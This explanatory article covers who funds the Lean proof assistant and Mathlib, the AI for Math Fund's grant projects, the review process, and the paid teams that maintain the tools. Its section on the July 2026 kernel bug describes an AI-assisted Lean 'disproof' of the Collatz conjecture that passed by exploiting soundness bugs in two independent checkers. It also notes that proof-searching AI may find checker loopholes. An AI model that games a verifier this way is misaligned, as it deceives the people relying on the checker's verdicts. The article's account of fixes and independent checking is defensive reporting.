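# The AI for Math Fund and the Lean Proof Assistant: Who Pays for Formal Mathematics

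## What Lean and Mathlib are, and who looks after them

Lean is an open-source programming language and proof assistant, in which people or AI systems write mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean by a community of volunteers and paid staff. The AI for Math Fund, a grant program of the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, pays for projects, many of which use Lean. Its founding donor is the trading firm XTX Markets. The teams that do the core work on Lean and Mathlib have other sources of money, including gifts made in 2025 by Alex Gerko, the founder and chief executive of XTX Markets. The two sets of funding are easy to confuse because the firm gave to one and its founder to the other, and Renaissance Philanthropy handles part of both. When Renaissance Philanthropy announced the fund's second round in March 2026, it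 described Gerko's gifts as support for "related projects" and left them out of the fund's total.

### One theorem in Lean

The following Lean code states and proves that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The statement runs from the theorem's name to the sign `:=`. It introduces two natural numbers, `a` and `b`, and two assumptions, labeled `ha` and `hb`, that `a` and `b` respectively are even. The claim follows the statement's last colon. The proof starts after the word `by`. In Mathlib a number is even if it equals r + r for some r, so the first line of the proof takes from `ha` a number `m` with a = m + m, and the next line does the same for `b` and `n`. The last line gives `m + n` as the number whose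 double is a + b and uses `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple equations and inequalities between whole numbers, to do the arithmetic.

Commands such as `obtain` and `omega` are tactics, small programs that construct the proof for the author. They produce a proof term, a single expression in Lean's core language that spells out every logical step. The kernel then checks that this expression is a proof of the statement. It does nothing else and is only about 8,000 lines of C++, according to *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026). If `omega` had a bug and produced a faulty term, the kernel would reject it. Bugs in tactics therefore do not endanger the soundness of the system, as the introduction to the Lean reference manual explains. A bug in the kernel is more serious, and Lean has had one, which is a reason to run the same proof through checkers that other people have written in other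 programming languages.

An author can also write `sorry` in place of part of a proof, and Lean will provisionally treat the missing part as an axiom. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. For a finished proof, the list should contain nothing beyond the three standard axioms of Lean's logic, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains.

None of this shows whether the statement means what its author intended. If the author had carelessly defined "even" as "equal to r for some r" instead of using Mathlib's definition, every number would count as even, and the kernel would accept a worthless theorem. Real cases are subtler. For example, Mathlib assigns the value 0 to the integral of a function that has no integral. This shortens many statements but can mislead a reader who expects the textbook meaning. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang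 (2026) therefore advises reviewers of Lean proofs to check the definitions with particular care and to prefer Mathlib's own.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how people and machines divide the work in practice. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released it as a Lean library of 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read in a day. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Only the statement needed human judgment, and number theorists had already vetted it because it was part of Mathlib. Machines checked the rest. Dozens of people compiled the library, two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the proof.

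Few Lean proofs get that much scrutiny. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 included Lean code for around 45% of them, but in many cases nobody had yet run such tests systematically, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena. As a precaution, the Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones, because an AI system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept may find a loophole as readily as a proof.

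Formalization means writing definitions, statements and proofs in a language that a proof assistant can check. In autoformalization, an AI system does this from ordinary mathematical text. It is then harder to be sure that a formal statement means what was intended, because no human chose it. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, a June 2026 presentation by researchers at Meta, describes a system of many AI agents that turned 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. The researchers count a result as a success only if the code compiles and has the same meaning as the textbook. Lean checks that the code compiles, but the researchers used a language model to judge whether the meaning matches, and they list this among the method's limitations.

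### What Mathlib adds

The example above is short because Mathlib already contains the definition of "even". It also contains the theorem, under the name `Even.add`, so an author who needs the fact can replace the three lines of proof with `ha.add hb`. Research mathematics rests on thousands of such facts, and without a library each author would have to prove them again. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026), a mathematician, considers this library the main reason to use Lean.

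Gaps in Mathlib add work to formalization projects. A project to formalize Carleson's theorem, a difficult result about Fourier series, took 28 contributors and 35,000 to 40,000 lines of new code, a good part of it basic harmonic analysis that Mathlib lacked. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* describes the library's coverage as broad but uneven, strong in algebra and thin in differential geometry.

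Mathlib's contributors keep everything in one library so that its parts fit together, which takes some discipline about definitions. For example, they treat vector spaces as a special case of modules, a more general structure, rather than defining them separately. Theorems about modules then cover both.

In August 2026 Rothgang put Mathlib at 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, with 770 contributors. *Growing mathlib* (Rothgang 2025) gave 230,000 theorems, 116,000 definitions and 650 contributors for October 2025, so the number of theorems grew by almost a quarter in ten months. Mathlib had about 2 million lines of code in October 2025 and about 2.1 million in June 2026, though line counts are rough because they depend on which files one includes.

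Mathlib is no longer the biggest body of Lean code. In November 2026 the AI company Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a library of algebraic geometry with about 16 million lines. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, the two paid teams behind Lean and Mathlib, are incubating Tau Ceti, a library in which AI systems write all the code and people set the direction. Mathlib stands out because experts have examined its definitions and statements, which is the part that the kernel cannot check. AI systems can now produce millions of lines of Lean code, but Mathlib's review process needs expert attention, which is much scarcer.

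### How a change gets into Mathlib

The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* describes how to add to the library. To add a new fact about even numbers, for example, a contributor copies the library on GitHub, a website for software projects, writes the new code in that copy, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the official version. Automated tests then compile the library with the change. The code must build without errors and contain no `sorry`. A contributor who used AI must say so in the pull request's description.

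A pull request that passes joins the review queue, where anyone may comment on it. Since Lean has already checked the proof, the comments are mostly about matters such as whether the definition is the right one, whether the name follows the conventions, and whether the result could be more general. For example, a reviewer might point out that a fact about even natural numbers holds wherever addition is commutative, and ask for that version. The pull request then leaves the queue until the contributor responds, and this can happen several times.

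Members of an official reviewer team, who are experienced contributors with a record of helpful reviews, can recommend a pull request for merging, but only a maintainer can approve it. After approval, a program called bors builds the library again with the change and merges it. By Rothgang's figures, about a third of merged pull requests had a reviewer's recommendation before a maintainer approved them.

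Mathlib's maintainers make the decisions. There were 28 of them in August 2026, up from 26 in October 2025, while the library grew much faster. Current maintainers invite new ones, and each serves a renewable two-year term. They try to settle disagreements by consensus, avoid majority votes where they can, and hold almost all technical discussion in public.

### Why an update can break other projects

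A Lean project records which versions of Lean and Mathlib it uses, and it keeps compiling with those versions. Upgrading can break its proofs, even though the theorems are still true. If Mathlib's contributors had renamed `Even.add` in the meantime, for example, every proof that used the old name would fail until somebody edited it. Proofs can also fail when contributors move a file or restate a theorem, or when Lean's developers change a tactic such as `omega` so that it no longer finishes a step it used to finish.

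Developers reduce the disruption from breaking changes by deprecating old names, which keep working for a while but trigger a warning. They still make such changes because some design mistakes become apparent only in a library as large as Mathlib, and fixing them takes more work the longer they are left. Lean had 12 releases in 2025. De Moura, its chief architect, promised in January 2026 that this would be the last year of significant changes to the language and standard library.

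But a project that stays on an old version misses everything new in Mathlib, and it cannot easily be combined with projects on other versions. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* says that because projects upgrade on their own schedules, a new library cannot build on several of them at once.

The AI for Math Fund supports a project for 12 to 24 months, but the code needs repairs for as long as anyone wants to use it with current versions of Lean and Mathlib. Code accepted into Mathlib is safer, because nobody can merge a change that stops the library from compiling. However, the repairs then fall to Mathlib's contributors and maintainers, and the project grant does not pay for their time.

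### The organizations and the money

XTX Markets uses machine learning to forecast prices and trades on the forecasts. It is also a large charitable donor, mainly to mathematics education and research. Gerko's gifts to Lean and Mathlib were personal. Renaissance Philanthropy designs and runs funds for donors. It awards the AI for Math Fund's grants and houses the Mathlib Initiative.

Convergent Research sets up focused research organizations, teams that build scientific infrastructure that universities and companies tend to neglect. One of them, the nonprofit Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), develops Lean itself. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean in 2013 and also works at Amazon Web Services, founded Lean FRO with Sebastian Ullrich in July 2023, according to its *About* page.

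The Mathlib Initiative started in September 2025. Oliver Nash, one of its senior managers, wrote in a forum thread opened by Massot (2025), *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion*, that it is legally a program of Renaissance Philanthropy and in practice a group of people whose job is to support Mathlib and its maintainers. The Initiative does not control the library. Its director, Johan Commelin, wrote that the maintainers keep the power to decide, and the Initiative's employees submit pull requests for review as other contributors do. Chris Hughes, a Mathlib reviewer, worried in the same thread that outsiders would miss this because the Initiative would be the only legal entity with "Mathlib" in its name.

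| Who pays | Who receives | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| XTX Markets | AI for Math Fund, at Renaissance Philanthropy | Grants for AI and mathematics |
| AI for Math Fund | Individuals and teams who apply | Projects with open-access results |
| Alex Gerko | Mathlib Initiative, at Renaissance Philanthropy | Staff and tools to support Mathlib |
| Alex Gerko | Lean FRO, under Convergent Research | New Lean features, especially an easier interface |

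The maintainers do not appear in the table because nobody funds them as a body, but some of them work for the paid teams. According to biographies on the Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers* page, five of the 28 are at the Mathlib Initiative and three are at the Lean FRO. Rothgang, also a maintainer, listed the Initiative alongside a university post in August 2026. So nine maintainers, about a third, work for a team that Gerko's gifts support. Two more work for Google DeepMind and the AI company Harmonic, and the other 17 are at universities or public research institutes.

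## What the AI for Math Fund's grants build

XTX Markets gave $9.2 million to start the AI for Math Fund in December 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko's XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024) reported. Tom Kalil, the chief executive of Renaissance Philanthropy, said the ultimate goal was to give mathematicians an assistant like those programmers already had. The fund received 280 applications, and so many were good that XTX doubled its contribution to $18 million, according to the University of Cambridge, one of the recipients. In September 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy announced grants from that sum to 29 projects, about one in ten of the applications. The grants averaged about $620,000.

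In March 2026 XTX added $13.5 million, bringing the total to $31.5 million. Of this, $10.5 million of the new money was for a second round of grants and $3 million was for small grants and other work to build the field. Renaissance Philanthropy's press release is dated March 5, 2025, but that must be a misprint, because it describes the 2025 winners and gives a deadline of March 30, 2026.

### How a grant works

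The first call for proposals had four categories: production-quality software, datasets, field-building (such as textbooks and courses), and high-risk ideas. A project also had to be unlikely to happen without the fund and able to advance the whole field. Renaissance Philanthropy reasons that some useful work goes undone because no single university or company has an incentive to do it.

Applicants go through two stages. In the first round, they sent a short application by January 10, 2025, and the fund then invited some of them to write full proposals. The second round worked the same way, with abstracts due in March 2026 and invitations in early May. *AI for Math Fund announcement* (Constantin, 2024) named seven advisers, including the mathematician Terence Tao.

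Under the 2026 rules on Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* page, individuals and teams anywhere in the world can apply for $100,000 to $1 million for 12 to 24 months of work. They must make all code, data and research results open-access and put preprints in public repositories. University of York's *Researchers receive £114k For new AI project* (2025) reports a first-round grant of about $150,000, and University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving* describes one of about $1 million.

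Seed grants of up to $100,000 pay for earlier-stage work such as prototypes, test datasets, trial connections between tools, and workshops. Applicants can apply at any time. Technion's *Renaissance Foundation*, a notice to the Israeli university's researchers, describes the grants as 12-month awards that could lead to larger projects. The fund also offered seven students ten-week places in the 2025 project teams for summer 2026, with stipends of $20,000 to $30,000.

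### The 2025 projects and their relation to Lean

Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* page lists the titles of 28 winning projects, one fewer than the 29 announced. The table sorts them by the descriptions that the fund and the universities have published, or by title if the title names a system, as "LeanTutor" does.

| Relation to Lean | Projects |
|---|---|
| Extend Lean or Mathlib (3) | Scalable Theorem Proving via Mathematical Databases; Bridging Proof and Computation; Domain Specific Documentation for Mathlib |
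| Use Lean (7) | A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements; Document-Level Autoformalization; Constraining LLMs for Theorem Proving; Game Over or QED?; LeanAide; LeanTutor; Mathbench |
| Work wholly or partly with other systems (6) | Copilots for Isabelle; Large Language Models for Lattice-Theoretic Reasoning of Reactive Programs; Leaning and Rocq'ing; GNN-SMT; Learning to do Math with Vampires and Spiders; A Principled Approach to Proof Search |
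| No proof assistant, judging by the title (1) | New Categorical and Topological Foundations For AI and Machine Learning |
| Unclear (11) | The rest, including Polymath Plus, Sketchpad and Vellum |

Isabelle and Rocq are other proof assistants. Vampire and SMT solvers are automated provers, which search for a whole proof without human guidance. "A Principled Approach to Proof Search" belongs with the automated provers because, according to UCLA, its researchers are developing a way to find proofs about logical formulas whose variables are either true or false.

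Many of the unclear projects probably use Lean too. Morrison (2025), in *AI for Math fund projects*, found that 17 of the 29 project abstracts mention Lean. At most ten or so of those are in the table's first three rows, which leaves about seven among the unclear titles and the missing project. The number of projects that use Lean is probably higher than 17. Pawan Ammanamanchi, who leads Mathbench, replied that Lean was a big part of that project although its abstract did not mention it.

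More than half of the projects use Lean, but the fund also supports other proof assistants. The $1 million Sheffield grant, at the top of the fund's range, pays for AI assistants for Isabelle. York's researchers also use Isabelle to prove that software behaves as intended.

The projects that use Lean have different aims. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Summer Fellowship* describes "Game Over or QED?" as a project to turn undergraduate exercises into levels of an interactive game. Mathbench's team is building tests of how accurately AI systems translate ordinary mathematical statements into formal ones. In "Constraining LLMs", researchers at Imperial College London address the more basic problem that language models often write ungrammatical Lean. According to Renaissance Philanthropy, their method limits what the model can write at each step to what the grammar allows. Grammatical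 Lean can still state the wrong theorem, so the method doesn't solve the harder problem of getting the meaning right.

The winners' list gives no names, so it does not show whether anyone at the Lean FRO or the Mathlib Initiative shares in a grant. The leaders of the LMFDB, Imperial, EPFL and Macaulay2 projects described below all work at universities.

### Linking a number-theory database to Mathlib

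The L-functions and Modular Forms Database (LMFDB) is an online encyclopedia of objects that number theorists study. According to Roe's *LMFDB* (2026), it holds 24 million L-functions, 21 million fields, 850,000 modular forms and 7.5 million varieties, which are geometric objects such as elliptic curves. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Scalable Theorem Proving via Mathematical Databases* counts more than a billion concrete statements in the database. Computing them took thousands of processor-years, and hardly any have a proof in Lean.

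David Roe and Andrew Sutherland of MIT, both managing editors of the LMFDB, and Chris Birkbeck of the University of East Anglia are using their grant to connect the LMFDB to Mathlib. Sutherland explained the need with an example in MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery*. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends at one point on a fact about the rational points of a particular curve (points whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions). Standard software easily confirms this fact, but nobody could realistically prove it by hand, and it may be hard to formalize.

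A simpler case shows how an unproved entry can become usable in Lean. The database has an entry for the elliptic curve y² + y = x³ − x². Four pairs of rational numbers satisfy this equation: x can be 0 or 1, and y can be 0 or −1. Substitution confirms these four, but it is harder to prove that there are no others. One could state that claim in Lean as follows:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem points_on_curve (x y : ℚ) (h : y ^ 2 + y = x ^ 3 - x ^ 2) :
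    (x = 0 ∨ x = 1) ∧ (y = 0 ∨ y = -1) := by
  sorry
```

Here `ℚ` stands for the rational numbers, `∨` for "or" and `∧` for "and". Other proofs can use the theorem despite the `sorry`, though `#print axioms` will flag those proofs. Mathlib doesn't accept `sorry`, so assertions like this one have to stay outside it, although the definitions they need can go in.

Unproved entries are useful because a person or AI system looking for a proof considers far more facts than the finished proof needs. Roe argues in MIT News that a searcher can draw on the whole database and formalize only the facts that turn out to matter. The team also wants tactics that search the LMFDB from within Lean. One example in *Lean and the LMFDB* (Roe 2024) is the claim that a finite group with two particular properties exists. A tactic could search the database for such a group and offer it as the example the proof needs.

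First, though, Mathlib must define everything that an entry mentions. The LMFDB explains its terms in short articles called knowls. *Lean LMFDB Bridge Project* explains that when Mathlib lacks a definition, a contributor submits one to Mathlib for the usual review and then links the knowl to it. A program collects the knowls into a blueprint, an outline of the mathematics with links to the parts that exist in Lean. The blueprint's introduction, *Lean–LMFDB bridge*, limits the work to number fields, elliptic curves and modular forms. The project's first goal is to define the labels that the database uses to identify each object.

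Some of these objects are much easier to write in Lean than others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial pointed out in the 2024 discussion that Mathlib describes an elliptic curve over the rational numbers by five rational coefficients that satisfy one condition, so it would be easy to produce Lean code for every such curve in the LMFDB. Modular forms were harder. Mathlib had a definition of them, but no good way to write down a particular one. The database stores the first coefficients of an infinite series for each form, and proving in Lean that a given series comes from a modular form was then out of reach.

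The project has become more ambitious since 2024, when Roe did not plan to work on proving the data correct or to connect the project to AI tools. MIT's *Bridging the LMFDB and Lean*, which announces a workshop for January 2027, includes work on certificates, extra data that let Lean check that an entry is correct. A factorization can serve as a certificate because it is much easier to check than to find.

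Factorizations help in finding the points of finite order on an elliptic curve, which are those that give zero when added to themselves enough times. On a curve y² = x³ + ax + b with whole-number coefficients, a rational point of finite order has whole-number coordinates, and either y is 0 or y² divides 4a³ + 27b². If 4a³ + 27b² is huge, Lean takes too long to find its divisors by trying candidates one by one. The slides *Torsion subgroups of elliptic curves in Lean* propose getting the factorization from the LMFDB instead. They also report that one person, working with ChatGPT and Claude Code, formalized a more general version of the theorem in a day.

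The team has released a Lean package called LeanBridge. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists five versions, dated from July 2025 to November 1, 2026. The last four mostly keep up with new versions of Lean, so they are better evidence of maintenance than of new features. By June 2026 some knowls linked to Mathlib, but Roe still described Lean downloads for each page of the database as a hope. Those downloads would prove only some of the claims on a page. Claims of completeness, such as that a list includes every curve of a certain kind, are especially challenging.

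It is hard to tell whether this project met the fund's criterion of being unlikely to happen without a grant. Roe posted the plan on December 30, 2024, when the fund was already accepting applications, so the post does not show what the team would have done otherwise. In the same discussion, Ruben Van de Velde, another Lean user, asked how the project would keep up with changes to Lean and Mathlib. Roe answered that missing definitions could go into Mathlib, but did not know where the Lean community maintains tactics.

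### Research papers in Lean

Buzzard leads a two-year project at Imperial to build a public dataset of theorem statements from recent journal articles. Jasutan reports in *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics* that four postgraduate researchers are to formalize hundreds of statements in Lean. The project avoids most of the labor of formalization because a statement needs definitions but no proof. Researchers can use the dataset to train autoformalization systems, or to test them by comparing a system's version of a theorem with the one in the dataset.

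Jasutan's article justified the project partly by saying that AI and proof assistants were limited to school-level mathematics. That claim is out of date, since an AI system had helped formalize a research-level theorem about sphere packing by April 2026. Lean checks only the proofs, so carefully chosen statements become more useful as AI systems prove more.

At EPFL, a university in Lausanne, a team that includes Maryna Viazovska and Viktor Kunčak is working on document-level autoformalization, the translation of whole papers into Lean. Whole papers are difficult to translate because their definitions and lemmas depend on one another, so the team starts from a blueprint that divides the work into smaller pieces. Its method combines language models with automated reasoning. EPFL's *Advancing Mathematics with AI* (2025) promised that the resulting tools would be open-source.

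The most substantial result on EPFL's project page is an April 2026 report on formalizing Viazovska's theorem about the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions. Viazovska and Auguste Poiroux, both members of the EPFL project, are among its authors. People and Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., each did part of the formalization, so the result is weak evidence of how well EPFL's own tools work. In November 2026, EPFL announced LeanFlow Web, a workspace for writing Lean proofs in a browser with an AI assistant. A workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, accepted a paper from the project on judging candidate proofs more efficiently.

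Companies such as Meta, with its textbooks, and Axiom, with its algebraic geometry, are now doing similar work on a larger scale. EPFL's team came up with its project in early 2025, when it was easier to argue that no company would do this work.

### Computer algebra and documentation

Macaulay2 is a program for calculating with systems of polynomial equations. Anton Leykin of Georgia Tech and colleagues at three other universities plan to connect it to Lean, so that a Lean tactic can send a calculation to Macaulay2 and use the answer in a proof. For example, to prove that x³ + y³ = 0 whenever x + y = 0, a computer algebra system can find the factorization x³ + y³ = (x + y)(x² − xy + y²). Lean can then check the factorization by multiplying it out, so the proof doesn't depend on the other program being correct.

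The connection should also work in the other direction. According to Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* (2025), Macaulay2 users would be able to formalize computer-assisted proofs in Lean with some help from AI. Leykin hopes the same design will later work with other computer algebra systems.

"Domain Specific Documentation for Mathlib" is the only project on the winners' list with Mathlib in its title. The list doesn't describe the project, but the title suggests guides to the library for people working in particular areas of mathematics.

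The fund's money has also helped produce an AI system that writes proofs in Lean. The paper about the system, *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), credits the fund in its acknowledgments but does not identify the grant.

### The 2026 round

Renaissance Philanthropy planned to choose the second round's projects in August 2026. Web and news searches in late 2026 found no list of winners, so it is unclear how much of the $10.5 million will go to work on Lean.

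## How paid teams maintain Lean and Mathlib

A grant from the AI for Math Fund lasts one or two years, but according to the Lean Community's *Mathlib's values*, Mathlib's maintainers agree to look after any code they merge for an indefinite period. They therefore review code strictly, because code that compiles today but depends on fragile details can take up their time for years.

### The $10 million gift

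Alex Gerko's gift of July 2025 pays for standing teams rather than projects. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, $5 million was for the Lean FRO to make Lean easier to use. The plan was to let people work with Lean partly in natural language and to connect formal proofs more closely with ordinary mathematical writing. The other $5 million went to the new Mathlib Initiative to widen and deepen Mathlib's coverage and to add features such as definitions that programmers need.

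Both descriptions emphasize new features and growth over upkeep, but the Mathlib Initiative made reviewing pull requests its first task. At the Lean FRO, the gift initially paid for extra staff to build the new interface, as Kim Morrison explained in the forum thread Massot opened. Other donors also support the Lean FRO, so repairs to Lean's kernel do not necessarily depend on Gerko's money.

### What the Lean FRO promised and delivered

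A focused research organization is a team with a specific technical goal and a limited life, run more like a start-up than a university laboratory. The model suits work that needs several engineers for several years and produces few papers, such as writing a faster compiler. It suits maintenance less well because the organization is temporary. The Lean FRO's second-year plan refers to "the next four years", which implies a five-year mission from July 2023 to around mid-2028.

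By then it hopes to have steered Lean toward self-sustainability. Its roadmaps for the third and fourth years list technical work in detail but include no plan for who will pay for maintenance afterward.

Mathlib shaped much of the Lean FRO's early work. In a review of its first year, the team reported that Mathlib had technical debt, meaning past design choices that slow later work, and that several changes had made the library less efficient. In response, the team changed parts of Lean's architecture and added expert staff. It also had trouble measuring its progress, because the time needed to check a million lines of Lean proved a complicated target and nobody could reliably calculate another measure, the "overhead factor".

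For the second year, the Lean FRO promised to clear enough technical debt for Mathlib to grow to 10 million lines, and to improve the pull request process. Mathlib is only about a quarter of that size, so its own growth has not yet shown whether the FRO cleared enough debt. The promise to improve the pull request process did not fix the review queue, which was still the main limit on Mathlib's growth when the Mathlib Initiative started work in late 2025.

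Results in the third year were mixed. The table compares several of the Lean FRO's promises for July 2026 with their status in its next roadmap, which covers September 2026 to February 2027.

| Promised for July 2026 | Status in the next roadmap |
|---|---|
| Release candidate for version 1.0 of the standard library | Basic modules still to be brought close to a stable form |
| Automatic code formatter | Still to be released |
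| New notation for step-by-step programs | Still to be completed |
| Faster memory use through stack-allocated objects | Design first, with programming to start in early 2027 |
| PDFs and interactive web pages from the same source | Working |
| Web version of Lean that needs no installation | In beta testing |

The Lean FRO also released the `grind` tactic and a new compiler in August 2025. Of the late items, the standard library matters most for maintenance, because every project that uses it may need repairs until the library is stable.

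The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists 208 changes in the August 2026 release. One change, a stricter rule for comparing types, can break existing proofs by stopping `simp`, a common simplification tactic, from using facts it used before. An author can switch the old rule back on while repairing the affected proofs.

The Lean FRO now plans six months ahead instead of a year because it thinks the field is moving too fast for longer commitments. It has decided not to build a debugger for now because it believes AI agents are already very good at finding bugs. Instead, it is developing lean-beam, a tool through which AI agents use Lean, and tests that show when a change to Lean breaks or slows other people's projects.

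### The kernel bug of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof". It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, but only because of a soundness bug, a fault that allows a false proof to be accepted.

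Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement from which every other statement follows, and reported the bug as issue #14576. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour, as de Moura recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO reviewed the fix and suggested improvements. A corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

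When the kernel checked one unusual kind of definition for new types of mathematical object, it dropped a part before checking it, so a nonsensical definition could pass. Ordinary Lean code would not trigger the bug, because the program that translates it for the kernel catches the error. Exploiting the bug required metaprogramming, which means writing code that constructs definitions and sends them directly to the kernel.

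De Moura's case for trusting Lean rests largely on its small kernel and on independent checking, and Kumar's proof got past both. The independent checker was a week-old copy of nanoda, a kernel Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof was built to exploit both bugs together.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested instead that AI models had recently become strong enough to find bugs like the one in Lean's kernel.

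De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, since defeating both kernels took two different bugs, but that users need current versions of both. The kernels must also be written independently. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its relevant part was translated directly from the official one.

Some users suggested restricting metaprogramming to block this kind of attack. De Moura called that misguided. An attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel must be able to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

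The bug was one of several that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another soundness bug, which Lean's developers fixed on July 22. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search the kernel for more mistakes. The August release contained 12 kernel fixes and improvements, including the fixes for both July bugs. According to its notes, five of the 12 fix soundness problems and a sixth may do so.

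Two of the five bugs could also make Comparator, a tool that rechecks exported proofs in isolation, accept an invalid proof unless the user also ran an outside kernel such as nanoda. Nanoda caught all the mistakes that Selsam's search found.

Lean needs a permanent team to deal with bugs like these. Outsiders found them, but somebody with detailed knowledge of the kernel had to be available to repair them, review the repairs and release a new version. Project grants cannot easily pay for people to remain available for this work.

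### Making independent checks routine

The Lean FRO's remedy is to make independent checking routine for everyone. Lean 4.35.0 includes the first version, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a protected environment. The `--paranoid` option also runs four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron.

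Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they all hold in some structure in set theory. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of `False`, provided that the set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. It can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

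The guarantee is limited because the official kernel checks the proof about con-leche, so the argument relies partly on the program that con-leche is supposed to double-check. A bug in Lean's compiler could also make con-leche behave differently from its source code. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug.

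The size of Lean projects is another problem. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines, and some Lean users have proposed libraries of over a billion lines. De Moura writes that the current way of using outside kernels will not work at that scale. The Lean FRO is developing more compact export files and ways to recheck only what has changed.

Checking what a theorem's statement means still takes expert review, which is the Mathlib Initiative's main concern.

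### The Mathlib Initiative and the review queue

When the Mathlib Initiative began work, about 300 pull requests were waiting for review, and the median wait was around two weeks. It set a target for September 2026 that 90% of review rounds should get a response in less than a week. Each round is timed from when a contributor submits a pull request, or finishes responding to earlier comments, until a reviewer next responds.

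The target covers how long contributors wait at each step, not how long a pull request takes to enter Mathlib, which also depends on the number of review rounds and how quickly the contributor makes the requested changes. A team could meet the target and still leave a difficult change under review for months.

The Initiative planned to hire an editorial team of research mathematicians who already knew Mathlib well. The team would judge whether each pull request was in scope, feasible and going in a sensible direction, then send it to a suitable expert for detailed review. The Initiative also planned a better display of the queue, training material for reviewers, and software to find and close abandoned pull requests.

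Web searches in late 2026 found no figures for the target, so it is unclear whether the Initiative met it. Reviewers still seem to be under pressure. The 2026 paper *MathlibPR* describes human review as a recent bottleneck on Mathlib's growth and introduces a test of whether language models can help. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman reports that open pull requests have been increasing, partly because of AI coding tools. Neither source gives reviewers' response times. The Initiative could have sped up reviews and still faced a longer queue, because AI lets contributors write code faster.

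Besides reviewing, it planned to agree on standards for when projects update their versions of Mathlib and to organize Mathlib's scattered documentation.

Renaissance Philanthropy handles the administration, including payroll and legal questions. The mathematician Patrick Massot considered this help essential because nobody in the community had the skills or wanted to learn them. Oliver Nash said the Initiative could stay within Renaissance Philanthropy indefinitely or become an independent nonprofit.

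### Who is in charge of Mathlib

Chris Hughes worried that outsiders would mistake the Initiative for Mathlib's governing body. Johan Commelin's assurance that the maintainers would stay in charge did not settle that worry, and nobody answered Hughes in the thread. A reader of the announcement of Gerko's gift could reasonably conclude that Mathlib has a management that accepts donations, because it states that Mathlib "announced" the funding and that Gerko would donate $5 million to Mathlib. The money supports a separate organization.

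In November 2025 the Initiative opened a public task list where anyone can ask it for help. Nash promised that its staff would consider every request, though they would close those too far outside its scope. The list lets the community influence what the paid staff do, but the Initiative still chooses its own priorities.

Maintainers have final approval, so they can block changes they do not want. Paid staff can still have considerable influence without formal power, because they have more time than volunteers and help decide who reviews a pull request. Some are also maintainers. Their influence may be useful, since the Initiative exists to do work that volunteers cannot keep up with, but it makes the line between supporting Mathlib and running it less clear than it is under the formal rules.

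### A separate library for AI-written mathematics

Some members of the paid teams have argued for caution about AI-written Lean code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues, including Commelin, Nash and Morrison, support large-scale formalization but fear that doing it badly would more likely cause lasting damage than just waste resources. According to Alonso's *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (2026), they would rather throw away poor AI-generated code and redo it properly, with AI's help, than try to clean it up.

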